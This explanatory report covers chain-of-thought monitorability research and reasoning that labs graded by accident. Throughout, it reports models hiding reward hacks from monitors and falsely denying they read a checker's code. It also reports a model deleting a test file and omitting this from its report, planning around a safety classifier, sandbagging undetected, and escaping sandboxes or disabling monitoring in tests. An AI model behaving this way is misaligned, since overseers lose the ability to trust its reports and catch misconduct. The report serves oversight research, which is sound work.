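### What happened in three tasks

The experiments used Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

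In the terminal task, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle and submit the answer to a checking program. The researchers had changed the expected answer at random, so the only reliable way to pass was to read that answer from the program's code. One version penalised output containing the word "verifier", the researchers' name for the program. In another, a judge model decided whether the output talked about reading the code.

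In the polynomial task, a 14-billion-parameter model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. For example, the derivative of x²(x² − 2) is 4x³ − 4x, which factors into 4x(x − 1)(x + 1). The penalty applied when the output contained the expanded form, here 4x³ − 4x. The model could avoid writing that form by using the product rule. The prompt included examples of this, but the model didn't follow them before training.

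In the hint task, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose "correct" answer was chosen at random. A hint in the prompt revealed the answer, such as a remark that a professor had named it. The penalty applied when the output mentioned the hint.

The researchers applied the same checks to the reasoning without using the results in training. The table gives approximate averages over ten runs. The training reward is the sum of the task reward and the penalty.

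| Task and penalised content | Found in reasoning, penalty only | Found in reasoning, both remedies | Training reward, penalty only | Training reward, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal: the word "verifier" | 0% | 85% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Terminal: talk of reading the code | 6% | 21% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Polynomial: expanded derivative | near 0% | 26% | high | 1.0 |
| Hint: mention of the hint | low | about as often as with no penalty | high | near 0 |

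The penalised model still submitted the right answer nearly every time in both terminal versions, so the lower reward in the judge's version presumably comes from continued penalties. Without a penalty, the judge found talk of reading the code in only 17% of the reasoning. The fall to 6% is large in proportion, but the monitor was already missing most cases.

The remedies helped least in the hint task. Each one alone kept the reasoning about as informative as it was without a penalty, but lowered the reward somewhat. Together they reduced the reward almost to zero. Because the reward depends on both answering correctly and not mentioning the hint, this could mean that the model gave wrong answers, or that it gave right ones and then mentioned the hint. The abstract of *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes the remedies as a Pareto improvement over ordinary training,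 meaning a gain in monitorability or task performance without a loss in the other, but this is true of only two of the tasks.

The four results are also not equally worrying. In the polynomial task, the unwanted behaviour was writing out the expansion, so when the expansion disappeared from the reasoning, the behaviour had stopped. After a reader pointed this out, the researchers agreed that the task shows a large change in the reasoning but not obfuscation. The hint task is much better evidence of obfuscation, because a model could reliably give the randomly chosen answer only by using the hint.

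A word search can also exaggerate how much a monitor would miss. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, July 2025) described an early version of the terminal experiment on Qwen3-4B. Penalising the phrase "ground truth" almost eliminated it from the reasoning, but the model typically just called the stored value "the answer", and anyone reading the text could still see where that answer came from.

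The judge's penalty had a more serious effect. Early in training, the reasoning said openly that the checking code contained the answer. Later, the model attempted the puzzle again in its reasoning without mentioning the code. In most attempts, its output even claimed that it couldn't read the code, although it had done so in the same turn. The researchers saw no such claims in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty had made the output less honest as well.

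The model passed 93.8% of the time without the judge's penalty and 82.6% with it. But those runs lasted only 10,000 attempts each. In one run of 40,000 attempts, the pass rate was 87%, while the judge's score for the reasoning fell to 0.05. The drop in performance may therefore not last long enough for a developer to notice the problem.

### Small models and easy cheats

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out in a comment on the July note that the hack was easy and probably required little or no reasoning. A model trained on a single task can also learn rules of thumb specific to that task. He asked how hard the researchers had worked to find the effect, since it would be fairly good news if it appeared only after much searching. They replied that both word penalties had worked the first time and that the judge's prompt had taken a few attempts. Another reader spent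 two hours checking the code for the judge experiment and found no errors.

Another comment in *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* is that a small model may hardly distinguish its reasoning from its answer, in which case a habit would spread from one to the other. Models that separate the two more clearly should show less spillover. This objection applies mainly to spillover through shared weights. Conditional spillover depends on how training assigns credit, so it can still occur in a larger model.

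None of the experiments produced encoded reasoning. The models left out steps they didn't need to write, or described one method after clearly using another. Drori and colleagues therefore see no conflict between these results and earlier findings that obfuscation is hard when a task requires written reasoning. This is only partly reassuring, because tasks differ in how much they require it. Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels of necessity and found monitoring failures at the lowest three.

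Larger models can also become hard to monitor when the grader looks only at the output and penalises nothing for appearance. Yan and Hewitt trained three models, the largest of them gpt-oss-120b, with rewards that contradicted the instructions. They trained a control version of each model with the correct reward and gave both versions the same prompts. There were three tasks:

- The prompt set a word limit, and the reward went to answers that exceeded it.
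- The prompt asked for scores for two responses that people had liked equally, one from Gemini and one from Claude, and the reward favoured higher scores for Gemini.
- The prompt asked for a correct program, and the reward went to programs that passed at least one test but not all of them.

At the end of training, the models with the faulty reward hacked in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor reading their reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the first task, some answers were three times the permitted length even though the reasoning was mostly about keeping within the limit. The average monitorability score, adapted for this comparison, was 0.13, lower than a monitor could get by flagging half the cases at random. The coding scores varied widely between repeated runs, so the average for that task is less certain.

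These models' reasoning mostly went on discussing the prompt while their outputs changed. The rewards did not make them hide a thought they would otherwise have written down. The training formula suggests a reason. If a model writes too much whatever its reasoning says, all its chains of thought earn the same reward, so training doesn't push them to become more accurate. In that case, leaving the reasoning ungraded protects it from pressure without making it informative.

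Yan and Hewitt address this by telling the model what the reward seems to favour. They collect attempts that earned different rewards and have a language model propose descriptions of what was rewarded. They keep the description that most helps an untrained model earn reward, then add it to the prompts during training. This raised the monitorability score by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the version of the score, and led one model to write "We need to produce buggy solution". The method exposes the hack without anyone having to know about it in advance, but a developer still has to correct the reward.

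### One model to think and another to write

Mind & face is a simplified form of a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has argued since 2023 against training chains of thought to look nice. He called the two models the shoggoth and the face, after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories that had become a nickname for the raw language model behind a friendly chatbot. The full proposal also puts a paraphraser between them:

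1. The shoggoth reasons about the task at length and reaches a conclusion.
2. The paraphraser, a separate model, rewrites this text in other words.
3. The face reads the rewritten text and writes the answer the user sees.

Developers can then train the face to be polite, tactful and compliant with their policies without changing the weights that produce the reasoning. In *OpenAI Detecting Misbehavior in Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025), Kokotajlo argues that developers can give feedback on either the process or the outcomes but should not mix the two. He lists the effects of the split and of the paraphraser as open questions.

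If the proposal works, deception should become easier to detect, because a plan to mislead the user would appear in the shoggoth's reasoning and a monitor could compare it with the face's answer. This requires a face that cannot scheme without written reasoning, which is a good reason to use a much weaker model for it. Using a weaker model is easier in a chatbot than in a coding agent, whose outputs include commands as well as explanations.

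The paraphraser is meant to counter encoded reasoning. The shoggoth's choice of words could come to convey information to the face that a monitor could not detect. Paraphrasing the text would remove that hidden information, provided that it changed every detail that could carry it while preserving the text's ordinary meaning. But a paraphraser that works only between the two models doesn't affect what the shoggoth encodes for its own later use. To disrupt that, it would have to rewrite the reasoning while the shoggoth was still producing it.

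Splitting the shoggoth from the face does not remove the incentive to deceive. If the shoggoth is also rewarded for answers that please the grader, training may teach it to plan openly how the face should mislead people. A monitor could see this plan, but developers who penalised it would be training on the reasoning after all. To avoid that, they would have to change the reward or discard the model, and a company might not discard an expensive one. Reward targeting reduces the problem where the reward can be separated into parts.

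The proposal would also increase the computation and memory needed to train and run models. According to *Can Reasoning Models Avoid the Most Forbidden Technique*, it would be harder to tell which of the two models was responsible for a good or bad answer, and switching between them would take time. Both sets of weights have to stay in memory, and the face has to reprocess all the text so far when it takes over. According to the July note, the proposal would at most double the usual computation, because a system could run both models for every token and use whichever result it needed. In the note's terminal experiment with the judge's penalty, training took 30% longer, with two models of the same size and no optimisation. A smaller face should need less computation.

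Companies that use a separate model to summarise the reasoning for users already have part of this arrangement. But the model that reasons usually also writes the answer, so training on answers can still affect the reasoning.

Nobody has shown how much spillover there is in the largest commercial models. The forum post that predicted the effect started from observations of two of them. A Twitter user had got Google's Gemini 2.5 to reason in kaomoji (faces made of text characters), and the post's author then got Claude to reason in Spanish, although the developers supposedly rewarded only the answers. The author took this as a sign that training on answers had shaped the reasoning through the shared weights. In a later update, the author suspects that the main cause was instead developers accidentally training the models on their chains of thought.

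## Reasoning graded by accident at three laboratories

A developer that decides not to grade reasoning still has to keep it away from the graders. Each attempt at a training task, called an episode, produces a transcript containing the task, the chain of thought, the model's actions and its final answer. The code that computes the reward must remove the chain of thought before passing the transcript to a grader. If a programmer forgets this step, the grader reads the chain of thought too, and its contents can raise or lower the model's reward. Training still runs normally, so the mistake can go unnoticed and carry over to the training of later models.

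A grader that sees a model's chain of thought can train the model to make it look benign, even without an instruction to punish thoughts about cheating like the one given to the monitor in OpenAI's 2025 experiment. A grader that rates answers for quality may give a lower mark when the reasoning beside the answer contains something unpleasant.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally exposed the reasoning of released models to graders. Google published measurements from a small training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning.

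### Errors at Anthropic

The earliest known case at Anthropic is Claude Opus 4, from 2025. Graders could read the model's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had no clear policy on whether to prevent this, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. Redwood credits Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models, with clearing the matter up, and cites Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* for the details.

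Technical errors caused the later cases. One exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of the training samples for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Another affected Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that this error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

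The faulty code was in three kinds of training environment (sets of tasks with the software and graders for them). In one, the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. The other two consisted of office tasks and a small set of STEM problems.

Code that calculated the reward could have access to the reasoning without being affected by it. For example, a program that compares a number with the correct answer ignores the rest of the transcript. But Anthropic acknowledges that the code with access to the reasoning sometimes included preference models, which predict which responses people would prefer and may well respond to the reasoning's tone and content. The 8% is therefore an upper limit on the share of episodes in which this error let reasoning influence the reward, and the true share could be much smaller.

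Anthropic lists one other exception to its practice of not training against chains of thought. It trained Mythos Preview partly to imitate transcripts from earlier models, and it selected some of those transcripts with the help of filters that had access to the reasoning.

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing the small error in Opus 4.6. It also says that the incidents don't represent Anthropic's safety work in general, because the company's case that its models are safe doesn't rest much on reading their reasoning.

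The problem continued in later models. Anthropic estimates that reasoning leaked into the reward calculation in 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Webull, a trading platform that carries company news. Anthropic calls this a lower bound and has introduced controls meant to bring the share below 0.1%. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though it lists as a limitation that they may be stronger than it believes.

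### Tests for a change in the reasoning

Anthropic does not know whether the 8% error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. It thinks the error could plausibly have affected the model's ability to complete a task without readable reasoning about it, and its ability to avoid mentioning a task while carrying it out. Anthropic tested both abilities, though not with this error in mind.

In one test, the researchers replaced the model's written reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems just as well. This is good evidence against encoded reasoning in mathematics, but the test cannot detect whether the model left something out. Letting a grader see the reasoning is more likely to cause omissions than encoding, since leaving out a remark is much easier than learning a code.

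Another test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a secret side task, and a monitor tries to notice the side task. In runs with long chains of thought, earlier models almost never completed the side task undetected. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, which Anthropic describes as a modest but notable change in the ability to control the content of reasoning. On a similar in-house test, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting. When models only had to keep a password secret from a persistent questioner, Opus 4.6 did best, although no model kept the secret reliably through long conversations.

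These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the grading error. Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error, and Mythos Preview is considerably more capable, which might by itself explain its higher success rate. Isolating the effect would require comparing Mythos Preview with a copy trained without the error.

Anthropic also tested whether feedback from a monitor could help a model disguise reward hacking. It gave Mythos Preview transcripts of hacks that its training monitor reliably caught and asked the model to rewrite them to look less suspicious. After a single attempt, the monitor still rated every hack as a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the monitor no longer rated about 40% of the hacks as severe. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against the monitor. But the result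 suggests why repeated feedback matters, and an exposed grader gives some feedback on every episode it scores.

Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of how it reaches an answer. Its own safety argument relies on a weaker claim, similar to the argument from necessity, that if a topic is missing from the written reasoning, the model probably can't be working through it in many successive steps. Models gain a little from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3", which gives them extra computation, but that computation has to run almost entirely in parallel. So Mythos Preview should be much worse at complicated tasks when it has to do them covertly.

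This claim would still hold if the model were somewhat less willing to mention things, but it offers less protection against behavior that needs little planning, which Anthropic says may include subtle sandbagging. The company judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low but higher than for its previous models. It also said that errors of this sort would be unacceptable in the development of more capable models.

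### Internal signs that the text omits

Researchers at Anthropic also looked for thoughts that appeared in Mythos Preview's activations but not in its writing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes two tools for this. A sparse autoencoder separates the activations into features, each of which tends to become active around one recognisable idea, such as a security risk. An activation verbaliser is a version of the model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. The verbaliser can invent details, so the researchers give its descriptions more weight when the same idea recurs across many tokens.

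In one training episode, the instructions prohibited macros and scripts. The model used macros anyway and put a label in its script stating that it had used none. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader and to misleading automated checks, neither of which the model mentioned in its text.

In another episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, arguing in its reasoning that deleting a file did not count as modifying it. It left the deletion out of its final report. For about a tenth of the tokens, the verbaliser's output described thoughts about a grader, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The model never mentioned grading in its written reasoning, although its instructions stated what most of its reward depended on. The sparse autoencoder showed features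 related to knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader. The researchers suspect the autoencoder was too small to have learned one.

In a third, more ambiguous case, a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features related to evasion and secrecy became active, though the text contained nothing about either. But the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model considered its plan legitimate, so the features may have represented getting around a check without representing it as wrong. The classifier blocked the new version too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

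Mythos Preview sometimes put such thoughts in its text. In one internal session, it accidentally saw the answer to its task, used it, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. It discussed this openly in its reasoning, where an ordinary monitor could have found it.

It is hard to say how common the silent cases are. Anthropic calls unwritten awareness of a grader rare. It also looked for a related phenomenon, awareness of being in a test, and found it in about 7.6% of the model's turns in automated safety audits. In most of those turns, the text did not mention it. In ordinary use within the company, Anthropic found such awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns.

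Such an internal sign does not prove that the thought influenced what the model did. Anthropic did not test whether awareness of a grader affected the model's behaviour in the episodes with the macros and the deleted test. It did test the effect of awareness of being evaluated, by suppressing the related activations in an early version of the model. Misaligned behaviour increased modestly, mainly because the model cooperated more with harmful requests, while deception and power-seeking hardly changed.

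A feature that is active during a bad action may even make that action less likely. In an episode where the model was searching for passwords and other credentials, strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe code made the model more likely to refuse to continue.

There is even less evidence that the grading error caused the silence. The observations come from several early versions of the model, and there was no version trained without the error to compare them with. The task with the macros resembles office work, one of the three kinds of task exposed to the error, but the deleted test came from a programming task, and programming was not one of the three.

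Other parts of the training could have had the same effect. Mythos Preview learned from the transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Training on answers may also have spilled over into the reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models write out considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. He puts more weight on this spillover than on the accidents, because Claude models do not seem to distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their answers and sometimes do their thinking in the answer.

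### OpenAI's evidence that little changed

In the same commentary, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping optimisation pressure off its models' reasoning. Soon afterwards, OpenAI disclosed a mistake similar to Anthropic's. A new OpenAI system that automatically detects training on chains of thought had checked past training runs and found that some graders had been able to read the reasoning of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes.

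OpenAI investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. It showed a draft to Redwood Research and added information in response to criticism. Redwood's resulting assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (May 2026), mostly agrees with OpenAI.

OpenAI's case rests mainly on evidence that the affected graders gave similar rewards whether or not they could see the reasoning, and that the monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

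OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning. In the amounts of training it tried, this pressure did not change the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of the experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

For the reviewer, this removed 80% of the extra concern caused by news of the mistake. It rules out a large, easily measured effect. The remaining concern is about an effect too small for OpenAI's reward comparison to detect, on a subject the monitorability score does not cover.

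The comparison of rewards could miss small effects. OpenAI found that a grader with access to the reasoning and one without it agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. If the two graders without access disagreed 3% of the time, as they plausibly could, the comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed the verdict in 1% of episodes.

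To show how such a small effect could matter, the reviewer imagines that GPT-5.4 Thinking sometimes mentioned a misaligned wish for power in its reasoning. Suppose it did so in 0.1% of the episodes that the affected grader scored, and the grader marked it down only in those. The share of all episodes with this penalty would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 1.5 in 100,000. In a million episodes, the affected grader would score 15,000 and penalise such a remark in 15. (The review prints 1.5 in 10,000, ten times too high for this scenario. That figure would be correct if seeing the reasoning changed the verdict in 1% of the affected episodes.)

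Even fifteen episodes in a million can amount to a lot of training, because frontier runs are enormous. OpenAI keeps the size of this run secret, but the reviewer guesses that it might have involved ten trillion tokens. An effect in 1% of the affected episodes would then involve up to 1.5 billion tokens, and the scenario with the misaligned wish about 150 million. The reviewer thinks the larger amount could exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor. The comparison is weaker for the smaller amount, but the concern remains. In the July 2025 research note, the model's reasoning changed a great deal during the longest run with the judge's penalty, which came to only 80 million tokens, assuming 2,000 per attempt.

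All this depends on the reviewer's assumption that the effect of weak pressure adds up in proportion. If access to the reasoning accounts for a ten-thousandth of the spread in rewards, N episodes would change the reasoning about as much as N/10,000 episodes in which access accounts for all of the spread. The simplest training algorithms behave this way when their steps are small. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against the assumption in practice but adds that the companies' own training teams probably know much more.

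In the imagined scenario, the model would learn to leave its misaligned goals out of its reasoning and otherwise reason as before. The monitorability score would not change, because the reasoning would still reveal the behaviour the tests check for. If the model later planned a damaging action, its reasoning would probably reveal that too. But OpenAI would lose a warning that the model was misaligned. The model might then misbehave in subtle ways that need no written plan, or pass its tendencies on to later models trained on its outputs.

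The reviewer puts the chance that the accident suppressed remarks of this kind at about 3%. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough episodes, or had models read enough, to know that such remarks did not occur at a rate of 0.1%. It would be harder to rule out that the training suppressed something related but less alarming.

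The conclusion therefore depends partly on trust in OpenAI. The reviewer finds the analysis very reasonable if the missing details support it, and somewhat weaker on the published evidence alone. It would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure people. It would help if OpenAI published the average difference in reward between graders with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the spread of rewards in training, because this would directly measure how much of the reward depended on the reasoning.

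### A measured effect at Google

Google has published a clearer estimate of how training pressure can affect chains of thought, based on an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. The analysis is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of this run to 36.4% by the end. Features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.

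If the 26% applies to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning increased from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. A monitor reading the reasoning would therefore have found slightly fewer hacks at the end, even though the model was hacking more.

Use of hacking terms dropped by 61%, but the share of hacks revealed in the reasoning dropped by only 28%, from 88.8% to 63.6%. The model had presumably begun to describe some hacks in blander words. The damage was also much less complete than in OpenAI's 2025 experiment.

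Google's comparison run is evidence against another explanation for the decline, that a model stops discussing a hack simply because the hack has become routine. After Google hid the thoughts, the model in a comparable run kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate throughout training. This is stronger evidence about cause than anything Anthropic reported on Mythos Preview, which had no such comparison. The two runs were similar but not identical, however, and Google calls the result evidence, not proof, that the pressure caused the decline.

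Because the run was outside production, the result does not show how much of the model's reasoning graders saw while Google trained Gemini 4 Argon itself, or whether this made the model conceal more. Cheng notes that Gemini models generally have more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's models do, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more than any current model. The comparison cannot establish that grading the reasoning caused this difference, because the companies' models differ in too many other ways.

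Google's result does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's experiments, which applied more pressure than the accidents did and left the reasoning unchanged. Google measured whether the model admitted to reward hacking while training made the hacks more common. In Google DeepMind's framework, this is a case of conflicting rewards, whereas a model can sound more or less confident without such a conflict. The reviewer at Redwood Research likewise expects some properties of the reasoning to change faster than others, and would like OpenAI to repeat its experiments on rare mentions of misaligned goals.

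### How to find an exposed grader

The simplest check is to read what the graders receive. An inspector samples episodes at random from the training run and looks for the chain of thought in the exact text used to calculate the reward. Redwood Research estimates that a sample of 100 would probably have uncovered the 8% error, provided the inspector knew the reasoning wasn't supposed to be there.

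If a fault affects 8% of episodes, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains no affected episodes is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. A sample of the same size has only about a 1% chance of including a fault that affects 0.01% of episodes. The table applies the same calculation to the other figures, assuming that the inspector recognises every exposed episode.

| Share of episodes exposed | Where the figure comes from | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
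|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 94% | 110 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | 199 |
| 0.1% | Anthropic's new target | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | Upper limit for the small Opus 4.6 error | 1% | about 30,000 |

Purely random sampling is inefficient when the fault lies in the code of particular environments. If that code exposes the reasoning in every episode it scores, checking one episode from each environment will reveal the fault, however small the environment's share of training. Redwood Research also suggests checking the most influential parts of training especially carefully. The small error in Opus 4.6 was concentrated near the end of training, where it may still have affected the model's behaviour.

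Developers can automate another check, in which they change only the chain of thought in a finished episode and recalculate the reward. If a deterministic program computes the reward, any change in the score proves that the program used the reasoning.

A grader that is itself a language model may give different scores to the same text, so developers have to score the original and altered reasoning repeatedly and compare the averages. Suppose the grader's scores on a ten-point scale typically vary by one point. If the altered reasoning shifts the average by one point, about 16 scores for each version give an 80% chance of detecting the shift by the usual statistical standard. But the reviewer of OpenAI's findings also considers a grader that mostly ignores the reasoning and changes its score by one point only 1% of the time. This shifts the average by 0.01 points, which would take about 157,000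 scores for each version to detect.

Drastic alterations help, because a grader is more likely to change its score in response to an open confession of cheating than to a change of wording. Even then, an unchanged score shows only that the grader didn't respond to that alteration. It may have read the reasoning and found nothing to penalize, and it might penalize something else in a later episode. Inspecting the grader's inputs shows whether it had access to the reasoning, and altering the reasoning gives an idea of how much that access mattered. Developers need both checks, because they can fix a leak without knowing its effect but can't judge a model already trained with the leak unless they know it.

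Redwood Research estimates that noticing the large error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of weeks, both small efforts for a frontier laboratory. Redwood speculates that many teams at Anthropic were building environments independently, that each could make the same mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It expects such errors to become more likely as companies hand more of this work to AI systems, which mainly optimize for whatever someone might check.

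## GPT-6 Astra and the decline in monitorability during 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra writes down less of its reasoning and is much better at keeping things out of its chain of thought when told to. OpenAI says in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it is fairly confident there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning. If so, chains of thought can become less informative even when a developer avoids grading them. OpenAI's measurements from the previous winter had given little sign of this.

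### The reassuring results before Astra

In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced the set of tests that OpenAI still uses. Any such test needs a way to know what the model did that doesn't depend on the monitor. The team used three:

- Intervention tests compare runs with and without some change, such as a hint in the question. If the hint shifts the model's answers, a monitor should find signs of its influence.
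- Process tests use problems with very few routes to the answer. If a maths problem can only be solved with a certain theorem and the model solves it, a monitor should find the theorem in the reasoning.
- Outcome-property tests use tasks whose result gives the behaviour away. If a coding task is impossible and the program passes its tests anyway, the model must have cheated.

In the intervention tests, the researchers told the monitor that the model had received the hint even when it hadn't. The monitor's instructions were therefore identical in runs with and without the hint, and it could distinguish them only by what the model had written.

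The results were encouraging. Most frontier models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that read only the actions and final answers, and a monitor that read everything generally did best. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the largest scale of the time did not materially lower the scores. When the team put pressure on the reasoning of some models, the tests detected the resulting drop in monitorability.

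Guan and colleagues also found ways to improve the scores. A developer could replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model performs similarly and produces more visible reasoning, but uses more computation. Asking the model follow-up questions and letting the monitor read the reasoning behind its replies also helped in many of the tests.

The researchers also warned in their paper that monitorability was generally quite low when a monitor could read only short chains of thought or only actions. They thought developers could manage this, because developers choose how long a deployed model reasons.

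In these tests, chance errors can look like concealed sandbagging, so in April 2026 Guan and colleagues released a correction for cases where such errors dominate. There is also less misbehaviour to detect in better-behaved models, so the suite includes harmless behaviours, on the assumption that if a model's harmless reasoning is easy to monitor, its misbehaviour will be easy to catch too. The team found some support for this in the models it tested.

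In March 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about their own chains of thought, an ability known as controllability. The company called this good news, since such models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning. Larger models were somewhat more controllable, but the gains tapered off as size increased. Controllability fell quickly with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, and with longer reasoning.

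### What Astra reveals by default

For Astra, OpenAI ran these tests again with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. It compared a monitor that read only the reasoning, one that read only the actions and outputs, and one that read both, as OpenAI's monitors do in practice. On average, the reasoning-only monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. The monitor that read both also did worse on Astra, while the action-only monitor did better.

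Most of the decline in the reasoning-only scores comes from Astra's chains of thought being shorter at the same reasoning effort (a setting that controls how long a model reasons) and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed in three tests: one with secret side tasks, one with impossible coding tasks and one with health questions where evidence was missing.

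The gap did not close in two others, which covered destructive actions and health questions that included a patient's opinion. In both, the added information changed Astra's answers, but the reasoning justified each answer as if Astra had reached it without that information, and more reasoning of this kind doesn't help a monitor.

Comparing the models at equal reasoning lengths helps explain the decline, but it makes Astra look more monitorable than it is in use. A developer who runs both models at medium effort gets much shorter reasoning from Astra, and at that setting Astra scored lower in almost every test. This also weakens the earlier argument that developers can choose how much a model writes, since they now have to pay for a higher setting to get as much text as before.

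The improvement in action-only scores is partly real. In two of the tests, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them. In the test with secret side tasks, however, both models secretly disclosed the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. OpenAI notes that Astra was no less intent on hiding them. In two further tests, the apparent gains came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

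### Control over the chain of thought

OpenAI measured controllability with CoT-Control, a collection of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding certain keywords. Long chains of thought are harder to control, so OpenAI compared models at similar lengths. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7%, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Astra was better with all eight types of instruction and on all three sets of questions.

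In one example, the instruction was to think about anything except the question. GPT-5.5 and Sol considered whether to obey and then wrote down a likely answer. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and then answered correctly. The question was trivia about an official's nickname, so Astra presumably remembered the answer and did not use the text about the desk to work it out. OpenAI found that Astra could not hide its reasoning on harder problems that required it to reason in writing.

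AISI tested Astra before release and found a similar jump. Astra followed a constraint on its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. These percentages are not directly comparable with OpenAI's because the tests differed. AISI, too, found that control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

A model with high controllability could shape its reasoning to mislead a monitor, but it won't necessarily do so without being asked. OpenAI therefore also tested how Astra behaves when it has a reason to hide something.

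### When Astra has something to hide

In most of these tests, OpenAI told Astra to misbehave and removed that instruction from the transcript before the monitor read it. The sabotage test began with partly finished coding sessions by OpenAI employees. In a simulated copy of the company's systems, Astra had to continue the work while secretly doing something like disabling monitoring or transferring protected model weights. In the sandbox test, it had to escape from a restricted environment and switch off a monitoring process. OpenAI also told it to attack a decoy server in another test and to underperform in two more.

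| What Astra had to do | Monitor reading only the reasoning | Monitor also reading the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage a company system unnoticed | evaded far more often than by Sol | almost never evaded |
| Escape a sandbox unnoticed | evaded mostly at low effort | never evaded |
| Attack a decoy server, knowing about the monitor | caught substantially fewer than the 100% it caught otherwise | caught 100% |
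| Answer questions badly and avoid detection | caught under 11% | caught close to 0% |
| Program badly and avoid detection | caught 0% | caught 2.1% |

Astra can leave sabotage out of its reasoning, but if the sabotage leaves a trace, a monitor can still detect it from the commands Astra ran. The specialised monitor in the sabotage test missed at least one case, which OpenAI published. OpenAI's less specialised production system sometimes gave Astra's sabotage too low a priority to page the security team, though it could still have raised a less urgent alert.

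Sandbagging leaves no such trace, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer. OpenAI told both models to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also said to evade detection, a monitor looking for sandbagging in the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but under 11% of Astra's. OpenAI counted a mistake as deliberate if the model normally answered that question correctly, so some may have been honest mistakes. That can't explain the difference, since OpenAI counted both models' mistakes in the same way.

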